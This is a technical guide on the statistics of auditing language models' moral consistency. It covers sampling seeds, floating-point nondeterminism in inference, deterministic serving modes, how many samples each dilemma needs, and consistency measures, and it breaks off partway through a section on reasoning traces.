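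Giving two wordings the same seed, which auditors sometimes do to make a comparison fairer, can make it less fair. Suppose a model recommends praise 62% of the time whichever option comes first, so the order has no effect on it. In the original order "A" means praise, and the sampler picks it when its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.62. In the reversed order "A" means honesty, and the sampler picks it when the number is below 0.38. If both orders share a number below 0.38, both give "A", and if they share one above 0.62, both give "B". Either way, the recommendation flips. The two orders therefore disagree 76% of the time with shared seeds, compared with 47% for independent draws. An auditor could easily mistake the extra disagreement for a strong effect of option order.

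Using the same seed for two models poses a further problem because models often divide text into different tokens, so the same random number can select unrelated words. Even within one model, two wordings of a prompt usually lead to differently phrased answers, and once the answers diverge, the same random number settles a different word choice in each.

One way to make draws comparable is coupled generation, in which two models share the same Gumbel noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) analyses this method.

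Shared noise works well for single-token verdicts whose meaning stays fixed. If the probability of praise is 0.62 under one wording and 0.57 under another, the verdicts differ in 5% of draws with shared noise, which is exactly the size of the shift, and in 48% of draws with independent noise. But the auditor has to control the sampler, and using the same seed for both requests does not guarantee that they share noise.

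### How the order of addition changes a token

The probabilities themselves vary because a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, but starting with 1 gives a total of 1.

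| Order of addition | After the first step | Final total in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| 0.0016 + 1, then + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the exact total, 1.0043, is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up. In the second row, each small number is too small to change the total from 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, gives the same total in both orders. Longer sums can produce many more different totals. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

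A model computes its token scores through a very large number of additions. Routines called kernels carry out these additions on a graphics processor (GPU), and the choice of kernel determines their order. One kernel might have a single processor core add a long list from start to finish, while another might split the list among several cores and then combine their subtotals. Splitting is faster when the GPU has little other work, because it keeps more cores busy.

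To save time, serving software groups requests that are running at the same moment into a batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A larger batch can lead the software to use a different kernel, which adds the numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. This shifts the token scores slightly, and if two tokens were almost tied for the top score, their order can change.

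An individual user sees answers to identical requests vary because other people's requests keep changing the batch. A server that received exactly the same requests in exactly the same batches would return the same answers. Many people attribute the variation to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but He shows that this is wrong for ordinary use of a language model. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

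Like batch size, reusing saved work can make identical requests give different answers. Servers save their work on text they have already processed, and reusing it changes how a request's additions are grouped (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*). This matters for an audit that sends one dilemma 100 times, since the first request may run from scratch and the rest from saved work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons on vLLM's standard settings and 4 of 14 on SGLang's.

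### How much the answers change

In September 2025, Horace He asked Qwen3 235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so counting distinct texts can greatly overstate how often a verdict would change.

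Xin and colleagues measured something closer to a flip rate. They ran a model on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems under SGLang's standard settings and changed only the server load. The answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a set of competition problems in BF16, one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 percentage points in accuracy and about 9,200 tokens in answer length. In FP32, both standard deviations were zero.

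The accuracy figure is alarming partly because the competition set has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. The share of heads in 30 coin tosses would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. In BF16, the text of the same model's answers diverged on over 90% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. Evidently, many changes in the text either didn't affect whether the answer was correct or cancelled out in the total.

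Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and concluded that BF16 may require substantially more runs, but their data only weakly support this. With 16 answers to each of the 30 competition problems, the four models' average accuracy in BF16 had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points across configurations. Changing the seeds alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 answers, the DeepSeek model varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

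### Why contested dilemmas are exposed

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across repeated runs. They ran four models on single GPUs, placing test questions in batches of 2 to 16 with other questions, and repeated each test 50 times. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, and those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most. The pattern was similar across models and GPUs.

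The softmax formula explains this. Rounding changed the scores by similar amounts throughout, but the same change in scores shifts a probability more when it is close to 50%. If rounding widens the gap between two tokens' scores by 0.1 at a temperature of 1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%.

In a contested dilemma, almost by definition, the model gives substantial probability to more than one verdict. If the verdict is the first token, its probability falls in the sensitive range. At a temperature of 1, a shift from 50% to 52.5% is hard to notice. Lower temperatures magnify any gap between scores, so the same disturbance moves 50% to 73% at a temperature of 0.1 and decides the verdict at zero. Rounding could therefore contribute to the intermediate violation rates that Libert and colleagues recorded at temperature zero.

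When a model reasons before answering, the verdict token itself may be nearly certain because it follows, for example, several paragraphs in favour of honesty. Rounding differences matter more earlier in the response. In the earlier greedy-decoding example, the opening word, "Honesty" or "Friendship", settled the advice. If those two words were almost equally probable, a rounding difference could reverse the recommendation.

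Yuan and colleagues recorded a near tie of this kind. In one run, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. When one token changes, the text after it tends to change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B with and without other requests on the server. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no further stretch in common.

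Rounding is more likely to change the text of a long reasoning trace than a short answer. If one token in a thousand were close enough to a tie for rounding to flip it, a 50-token answer would diverge about 5% of the time and a 2,000-token trace about 86% of the time. A diverging trace can still reach the same verdict. Didenko and colleagues found near-perfect repeat rates for most models at temperature zero, which suggests that verdicts change far less often than texts do, at least when answers are brief.

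Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches. Their tests differed in hardware and in what they held fixed, so an auditor shouldn't rely on either pattern to choose a batch size.

### Ways to make answers repeatable

To fix this, He wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 after he improved one of the kernels.

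Later estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely. In 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues measured delays per token up to 10.3 times those of the standard setting on larger models spread over several GPUs. Their system, Detent, keeps faster kernels but stops the batch from influencing which kernel runs, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard setting.

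Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a deterministic mode, which is off by default. An older version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* ruled out reproducible results for a live server because vLLM's developers considered it almost impossible to control how requests were grouped. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now covers live servers but still describes the feature as a beta. The feature works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and reproducing results requires the same hardware and vLLM version. SGLang's mode supports several kernel libraries and lets each request carry its own seed.

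Turning on deterministic mode does not guarantee exact replay. Qin and colleagues tested recent versions of vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, every comparison matched in vLLM's deterministic mode and in one of two SGLang configurations. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in every category, including when only the batch changed. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the scores need not change a verdict, but an auditor who promises exact replay should test the model being audited. Sending one prompt 50 times amid varying traffic is a reasonable check. When LMSYS did this with Qwen3 8B, the prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

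Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and reusing saved work cannot change the scores. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

An auditor running an open model can sometimes avoid special kernels by controlling the batch. For offline jobs, vLLM has a setting that makes the grouping of requests repeatable. *BlockLock* (2026) applies a similar idea to servers by fixing the size and shape of each batch. It uses standard kernels but wastes computation on empty slots when there are few requests.

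Another remedy is to run the model in FP32, a higher precision that makes rounding differences so small that they rarely change a token, even across different GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee this consistency across GPUs. However, FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

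Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which generates a run of tokens at full speed and then checks them by replaying them in a block of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the additions in the same order whatever the server's load. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the replay's token at that point, and generates the rest again. More than half of requests needed no correction. Users can request checking for individual requests, and Gond and colleagues name safety audits as a use for it. With one such request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 with no checking and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

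Repeated sampling leaves the rounding alone and measures its effect as part of the overall variation.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost | Open to an auditor with only an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same answer whatever the load, on matching hardware and software | From a few per cent to several times the running time | No |
| FP32 arithmetic | Far fewer changes, even across GPUs | About twice the memory and time | No |
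| Verify and roll back | Same answer for selected requests | Small when few requests need it | No, unless the provider offers it |
| Repeated sampling | An estimate of the verdict distribution | More requests | Yes |

An auditor who has only an API cannot choose the kernel, the precision or the batch, even if the API accepts a seed. They can still keep server load from distorting a comparison between two wordings by alternating them. If all the requests with one wording ran at a quiet hour and all those with the other at a busy one, a difference in the answers could come from the load rather than the wording. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, also warn that commercial services may store answers and reuse them without disclosing it. Long answers that repeat word for word at a temperature of 1 would be a warning sign of this.

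### Whether exact replay is worth the cost

Most claims in a moral consistency audit are about a distribution, such as "the model recommends praise about 62% of the time". Replaying the same 100 seeds returns the same 62 answers in favour of praise, with the same sampling error, so it can't show whether the true rate is nearer 55% or 70%. Sampling another 100 answers with new seeds can show this and doesn't require special kernels.

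Aggregate results are often stable even when individual answers vary between runs. Pinhanez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct the same general-knowledge questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the ten runs, although it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 62% of the questions. Sampling also makes small numerical shifts hard to detect. If server load moved a verdict's probability from 62% to 64%, an auditor would need roughly 9,000 answers under each condition to have a good chance of detecting the change.

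The extra running time matters too. If deterministic mode takes 34% longer, the same machine time would produce 134 ordinary answers instead of 100, and the margin of error around 62% would shrink from 9.5 points to 8.2. Giving that up is a modest sacrifice. If deterministic mode takes ten times as long, the same machine time would produce 1,000 ordinary answers with a margin of 3 points, which is too much to give up for a claim about a rate.

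Exact replay is more valuable when someone needs to check the audit's records. Another team can regenerate each logged answer and find any that the auditor altered, mislabelled or produced with the wrong prompt. If the team only checked that the overall percentages matched, it could miss a few such errors. Exact replay also helps when the claim concerns a particular answer, such as one piece of dangerous advice. It is useful too when the audit uses greedy decoding and reports a single verdict per dilemma, because a rounding difference can reverse that verdict and there are no other samples to show that it was nearly a tie.

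## How many samples each dilemma needs

A model that recommends praise in the white-lie dilemma 62% of the time will recommend it all three times in about 24% of three-answer tests. An auditor who stopped at three answers could easily mistake that for a firm verdict. The number of answers needed depends on the measure of consistency and on whether the auditor wants to describe one dilemma, a fixed list of them, or dilemmas in general.

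### Three measures of consistency

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt give the same verdict. If the model gives verdict k with probability p_k, this chance is Σ p_k². To estimate it from n answers, of which n_k give verdict k, the auditor counts the matching pairs:

A = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With 62 answers for praise and 38 for honesty, A is 0.52. The estimate is right on average for any n of two or more. Adding the squares of the observed proportions instead overestimates agreement, because it counts every answer as agreeing with itself. With three answers from the white-lie model, it gives 0.69 on average, when the true figure is 0.53.

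Unanimity over n runs is the share of dilemmas on which all n answers match. For one dilemma, the probability that all n answers match is Σ p_k^n, where p_k is the probability of answer k. This probability falls as n grows, so a unanimity figure means little unless n is reported with it. For example, a model that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time is unanimous in 86% of three-run tests, 60% of ten-run tests and 46% of fifteen-run tests.

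An auditor with only a few answers per dilemma may still want to predict whether many answers would all agree. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) study the closely related problem of estimating the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task on all of k attempts. Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates this chance, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time. Five answers will all match in 59% of tests, and in those tests this method gives a 100% chance that 60 answers would match, when the true chance is 0.2%.

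Tironi and colleagues instead fit one curve to the success rates of all the tasks, using a mixture of Beta distributions (flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1), and use it to calculate the chance for any k. With ten attempts per task and k = 60, this cut the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 4.9. For a dilemma with two possible verdicts, an auditor would calculate the chance for each verdict and add the two, since the answers could all agree on either one. The researchers tested the method only on mathematics and science questions, and they recommend direct counting whenever there are at least k answers.

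Normalised entropy uses the whole verdict distribution:

NE = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

Here K is the number of possible verdicts. The measure is 0 when the model always gives the same verdict and 1 when it gives all K equally often. Entropy calculated from observed proportions is too low because a small sample tends to miss rare verdicts. The shortfall before dividing by ln K is, by a standard approximation, (m − 1)/(2n), where m is the number of verdicts the model ever gives and n is the number of samples.

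Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 15 answers sorted into five verdicts. For a model that uses all five, the shortfall is 4/30, or 0.133. Dividing by ln 5 (1.61) to put entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 reduces the shortfall to 0.083, so a model that picked verdicts uniformly at random would score about 0.92 instead of 1. For a model that uses only two verdicts, the normalized shortfall is 0.021.

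Their formula does not correct for this bias. The models' average entropies ran from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, so even a shortfall of 0.02 is not trivial. There is no shortfall on dilemmas where a model always gives the same answer, so the bias lowers the entropies of unstable models most, and the real gap between these two is probably a little wider than the published one. Auditors also cannot compare an entropy from 15 answers with one from 100 unless they correct both.

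### What identical answers prove

When all n answers match, every one of these measures reports perfect consistency. The auditor can still put a limit on how often the model would say something else. If other verdicts have a combined probability q, a run of n answers without any of them has probability (1 − q)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical answers | Other verdicts could still make up as much as |
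|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three matching answers don't rule out that the model usually gives a different verdict. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't capture this uncertainty because it is zero whenever all the answers match. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more generally against using error bars based on the central limit theorem, such as this one, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

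### One dilemma, a fixed list, or dilemmas in general

Suppose an auditor has 200 dilemmas in which a model can recommend kindness or candour. On half of them it recommends kindness 90% of the time, and on the other half 10% of the time, so the average is 50%. Every dilemma lies 0.4 from that average, which makes the variance between dilemmas, σ²_between, equal to 0.16. The variance of a single answer within a dilemma, σ²_within, is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With M dilemmas and n answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

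σ²_between/M + σ²_within/(Mn)

Sampling more answers per dilemma reduces only the second term. If the claim is only about these 200 dilemmas, the first term drops out. For a claim about one dilemma, the variance is σ²_within/n. The table gives the standard error for each claim, in percentage points.

| Answers per dilemma | Total requests | Dilemmas of this kind | These 200 dilemmas | One dilemma |
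|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

For a claim about dilemmas of this kind, collecting ten answers per dilemma instead of one takes 1,800 more requests and reduces the error by 0.6 points. Using the same 2,000 requests on 2,000 different dilemmas would reduce it to 1.1 points. For a claim about a single dilemma, the error has no such floor, and a hundred answers give an estimate ten times as precise as one answer does.

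The example is about which way the model leans. An audit of consistency needs at least two answers per dilemma, because measuring agreement requires comparing answers. The same formula still works, with each dilemma's pairwise agreement as its score.

### What NIST's mixed models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered AI 800-3. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on one set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for its performance on all questions like them. Evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean.

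The choice changes the error bar. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, explains that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed set. In the table above, that formula gives an error of 3.5 points with one answer per dilemma, but the error for these 200 dilemmas is 2.1. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ beyond it.

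The main addition is a method, the generalised linear mixed model. This is a regression that estimates the pull of every question together with the tendency of every model. For a moral audit with two verdicts, a simple version would be

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a_model + u_dilemma + w_wording

Here p is the probability of one of the verdicts, and a_model is the model's overall tendency toward that verdict. u_dilemma and w_wording are the effects of the particular dilemma and phrasing. The software assumes that each set of effects follows a normal distribution and estimates its spread. A large spread for w_wording means that phrasing strongly affects the verdict.

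If a model answers a dilemma only three times and gives the same verdict each time, the regression puts the probability of that verdict below 100%, because it moves the estimate towards what the model does on the other dilemmas. The more answers there are, the smaller this adjustment is. Keller and colleagues compared 22 models on three benchmarks and found that the method also gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging.

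The regression also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on each table problem than on each argument. In a moral audit, the same calculation could distinguish a model that consistently recommends kindness in some dilemmas and candor in others from one whose recommendation varies within every dilemma, even if both recommend kindness half the time.

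The regression relies on several assumptions, and the assumption of a normal distribution is the most likely to fail for ethics. A model may give the same answer every time on most dilemmas and answer almost at random on a few, a pattern that does not follow a normal distribution. An auditor can check this assumption by comparing the observed unanimity rate with the rate the fitted regression predicts.

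Simple versions also assume that a dilemma affects every model the same way. *TRIAGE* (2024), an ethics benchmark built on mass-casualty simulations, instead lets each question affect each model differently. Its models answered every question nine times, under combinations of prompt and syntax. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the same kind of regression, with consistency as one of the outcomes.

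### When to cluster by dilemma

An auditor who prefers plain averages still has to allow for repeated answers to the same dilemma. Suppose the audit asks about each of 200 dilemmas in five wordings, ten times per wording. Treating the resulting 10,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But 50 answers about one white lie are little evidence of how the model will answer other dilemmas. If wording makes no difference, the true standard error for dilemmas of this kind is 2.8 points, almost six times as large.

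Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between answers to the same dilemma. For every pair of answers to the same dilemma, the formula multiplies their differences from the overall average and adds the products to the variance. When answers to a dilemma tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every dilemma has the same number of answers, the auditor can get practically the same result by averaging the 50 answers to each dilemma and computing the standard error from the 200 averages. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

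An audit should cluster by dilemma whenever a dilemma contributes more than one row and the claim extends to other dilemmas. If the dilemmas come in families, such as one lie told to a friend, a colleague and a sister, it should cluster by family instead. A claim about only these 200 dilemmas and these wordings needs no clustering, just the variance within each prompt.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. For that case, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* favours a Bayesian calculation that gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution.

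### Testing the claim about the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's March 2026 study shows how much results can depend on the choice of measure. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B at a temperature of 0.4. Each model judged every Reddit post three times and also judged a random sample of 200 posts 15 times. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of every post. Some versions added a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", which flipped 10.8% of verdicts.

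The 7.5% flip rate for small surface edits can't be fairly compared with the average noise floor of 8.3%, because that floor counts any mismatch among three runs, which makes it too high. The floor should be measured the same way as flips, by comparing one new answer with the majority answer from three runs.

The published figures give a range for the matched floor. Suppose a model gives a post one of two verdicts, with probabilities p and q. Three runs fail to match with probability 3pq, and a fresh answer differs from the majority of three with probability pq(1 + 4pq). The ratio of the second probability to the first is (1 + 4pq)/3, which is close to one third when one verdict is nearly certain and exactly two thirds when both are equally likely. The matched floor therefore lies between one third and two thirds of the published floor.

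| Model | Published floor | Matched floor (calculated) | Flip rate for surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3% to 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1% to 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3% to 6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5% to 8.9% | 8.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 2.8% to 5.5% | 7.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not report the matched floors, which are calculated here from the published ones. The calculation assumes that a model gives at most two different verdicts on the same post. This is nearly right, since they excluded only 40 posts for producing three different verdicts in three runs.

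By this estimate, surface edits change verdicts. For three of the four models, the flip rate is above the whole range expected from resampling, clearly for GPT-4.1 and Claude and narrowly for Qwen. Resampling alone could explain only DeepSeek's flips. The effect of surface edits is small, though, at 2 to 5 percentage points on average, and resampling still accounts for between a third and three quarters of the surface flips.

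Another auditor can avoid the algebra by sending each original post a fourth time and comparing the new answer with the majority of the first three. This would have added 11,756 requests to this study, less than a tenth of the number the altered posts required.

The 24.3% flip rate for changes of point of view is far above any floor, but some of the flips may come from new verdict labels rather than the narration. The retold posts had their own instructions and labels because the forum's acronyms would have made no sense there. Instructions alone can have a large effect. When the researchers left the posts unchanged but asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5%.

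Those last two figures aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3%, because they come from 100 posts chosen to balance four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, which is the most stable kind. The balanced sample therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts. To test the claim that instructions matter more than anything else in the study, all the effects would have to be measured on the same posts.

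### Whether wavering predicts flipping

If posts with high entropy are also the ones that flip when reworded, an auditor could find fragile dilemmas just by repeating the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report correlations between entropy and flip rate of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, in their abstract, but 0.23 to 0.49 in the body of the paper.

The lower figures are the right ones for prediction because they come from a split sample. Entropy is calculated from runs 2 to 15, and the altered posts are compared with the verdict from run 1. The higher figures probably come from an analysis without the split. When the same runs are used for both, one odd answer can by chance raise a post's entropy and also make its reference verdict unusual, so that later, more typical answers are counted as flips.

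The split-sample figures may somewhat understate the underlying link, because a single run is a noisy reference. They are also imprecise. With 200 posts, the 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about 0.09 to 0.36.

Repeating a question finds some fragile dilemmas but misses many others. Even a correlation of 0.49 means that entropy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in flip rates. At an entropy of 0.05, which is close to perfect consistency, the fitted chance of a flip was still 15% to 25%.

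### Subtracting the noise

Libert and colleagues build the noise floor into the score. Their stability measure starts with the rates at which a model takes the action under five paraphrases, at one level of stakes. They calculate the variance of the five rates and subtract p̄(1 − p̄)/100, where p̄ is the average rate. This is the variance that 100 random answers per paraphrase would produce even if the wording had no effect. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. They then repeat this for all five levels of stakes and combine the results:

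S = 1 − √(average of σ²_paraphrase / 0.30)

The divisor, 0.30, is the largest variance five rates can have, which occurs when two are 0% and three are 100%. A score of 1 means wording has no detectable effect.

Suppose the five rates are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% at every level. Their variance is 0.00625, of which sampling explains 0.0025. Subtracting the sampling part leaves 0.00375, which gives a score of 0.89, compared with 0.86 without the subtraction.

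The correction matters more with fewer answers. Without it, a perfectly stable model that takes the action half the time would score about 0.91 from 100 answers per paraphrase and about 0.71 from ten. With it, the model would score roughly 0.96 and 0.87, still short of 1 because setting negative variance estimates to zero removes the underestimates but keeps the overestimates. Scores from audits with different sample counts are therefore not quite comparable, although the correction brings them much closer.

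Libert and colleagues chose 100 answers based on a power calculation. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. They estimated that 100 answers would give over 80% power to detect paraphrase effects with a standard deviation of 5 points, which corresponds to a score of 0.91, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A rough check with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between rates, supports this for most cases. With all five levels of stakes pooled, the power is about 75% if the model takes the action half the time, and over 90% if it does so 20% or 80% of the time. At a single level, with rates near 50%, the power is only about 30%, so 100 answers per paraphrase are too few to show that a model is stable at that level.

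### Counts for screening, comparing and certifying

| Purpose | Answers | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for contested dilemmas | 5 to 10 each | All of them | Catches a 20% minority verdict 67% to 89% of the time |
| Comparing two models' consistency | 10 each per model | About 200 | 80% chance of telling 5% repeat disagreement from 10% |
| The same, with dilemmas in good supply | 2 each per model | About 430 | The same |
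| Certifying one case | 59 per wording, all identical | 1 | Other verdicts under 5%, with 95% confidence |

Screening only has to find the dilemmas on which a model's verdict varies. If a model gives its less common verdict 20% of the time, three answers will include both verdicts 48% of the time, five answers 67% and ten answers 89%. If it gives that verdict 10% of the time, the figures are 27%, 41% and 65%. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked each of 300 questions five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. They then dropped every question on which paraphrasing changed any model's stance, which left 145. Five answers are a weak basis for a stance on a close question, because with a 62–38 split, the majority of five is the model's less likely verdict 28% of the time.

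Spreading the five or ten answers over several wordings makes the screen more useful, because it also catches dilemmas whose verdicts are steady under repetition but not under rewording. Dilemmas that split then need a fresh batch of answers to estimate how often the model gives the minority verdict. Reusing the screening answers would overestimate that rate, because a dilemma enters the second round only if it split in the first. For example, if a model gives the minority verdict 5% of the time, any five-answer screen that splits will have a minority share of at least 20%.

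For comparing models, Miller gives a formula for the number of dilemmas. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, it is

M = 7.85 × V/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance, across dilemmas, of the difference between the two models' scores. In his example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. He puts the variance that remains after unlimited answers at 1/9, but his assumptions give 1/12, which changes those figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

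For consistency, suppose two answers to the same dilemma disagree 5% of the time for one model and 10% for the other. With two answers per dilemma, each score is either "agree" or "disagree". V is then at most about 0.14 if the two models' inconsistencies are independent, and the auditor needs 432 dilemmas. With ten answers per dilemma, the auditor needs 80 dilemmas if each model is equally inconsistent on all of them, or about 200 if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few dilemmas where the model is equally likely to give either answer. Two answers per dilemma therefore use requests efficiently, while ten make sense when good dilemmas are scarce.

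The advice is less clear for comparing which way models lean. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right answers. When both models answered the same questions and were compared question by question, randomness in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

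Moral verdicts may not follow that pattern. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, two different models disagree on about 29% of posts, while two runs of the same model disagree on only about 6%, a figure derived from their three-run results. Averaging over many runs would remove only about a fifth of the variance in a paired comparison, so adding dilemmas would help more. This is partly because they used a temperature of 0.4, and averaging could help more at a temperature of 1.

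Adding dilemmas also improves reliability only up to a point. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed rankings of AI agents, which depend on both the model and the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools. In the benchmarks they studied, even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each benchmark had used only two or three scaffolds. In a moral audit, wording plays a role similar to that of the scaffold. If some models do better under one phrasing and others under another, a thousand dilemmas in a single phrasing will give a precise ranking for that phrasing only.

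Certifying a single case takes the most answers. Fifty-nine identical verdicts support the claim that the model gives any other verdict less than 5% of the time. But a model that gives other verdicts only 1% of the time would pass this test just 55% of the time. Allowing one different verdict in 93 answers gives the same assurance, and the same model would pass 76% of the time.

The auditor has to choose the plan before sampling. Suppose they start with 59 samples and extend to 93 only after seeing one dissenting answer. A model with a true dissent rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Certifying many dilemmas also produces false passes, since among 100 dilemmas with a true dissent rate of 5%, about five will produce 59 identical answers by chance.

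The certificate also covers only the wording that the auditor tested. If the auditor samples five wordings 12 times each and all 60 answers agree, the upper bound on the average rate of other verdicts across the five wordings is about 5%. For any single wording, the bound is 22%.

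## How much reasoning to allow before the verdict

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking, called a trace, before it answers. Each sample is a trace plus the verdict at its end, and two traces about the same dilemma can end in opposite verdicts. The amount of reasoning an auditor allows can change both the verdicts and how well they agree.

### Adding up the traces

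The probability that a model gives verdict v to prompt x is

P(v | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(v | x, z)

Here z is a trace, P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(v | x, z) is the probability that verdict v follows it. The sum runs over every trace the model could write. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) define a model's answer probabilities this way in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. There are too many traces to add up, so they sample some and count the answers.

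Suppose that in 60% of its reasoning traces on the white-lie dilemma, a model focuses on the friend's feelings and then recommends praise with probability 0.99. In the other 40%, it focuses on the years the friend might waste and then recommends praise with probability 0.02.

| Trace | Share of traces | Probability of praise afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
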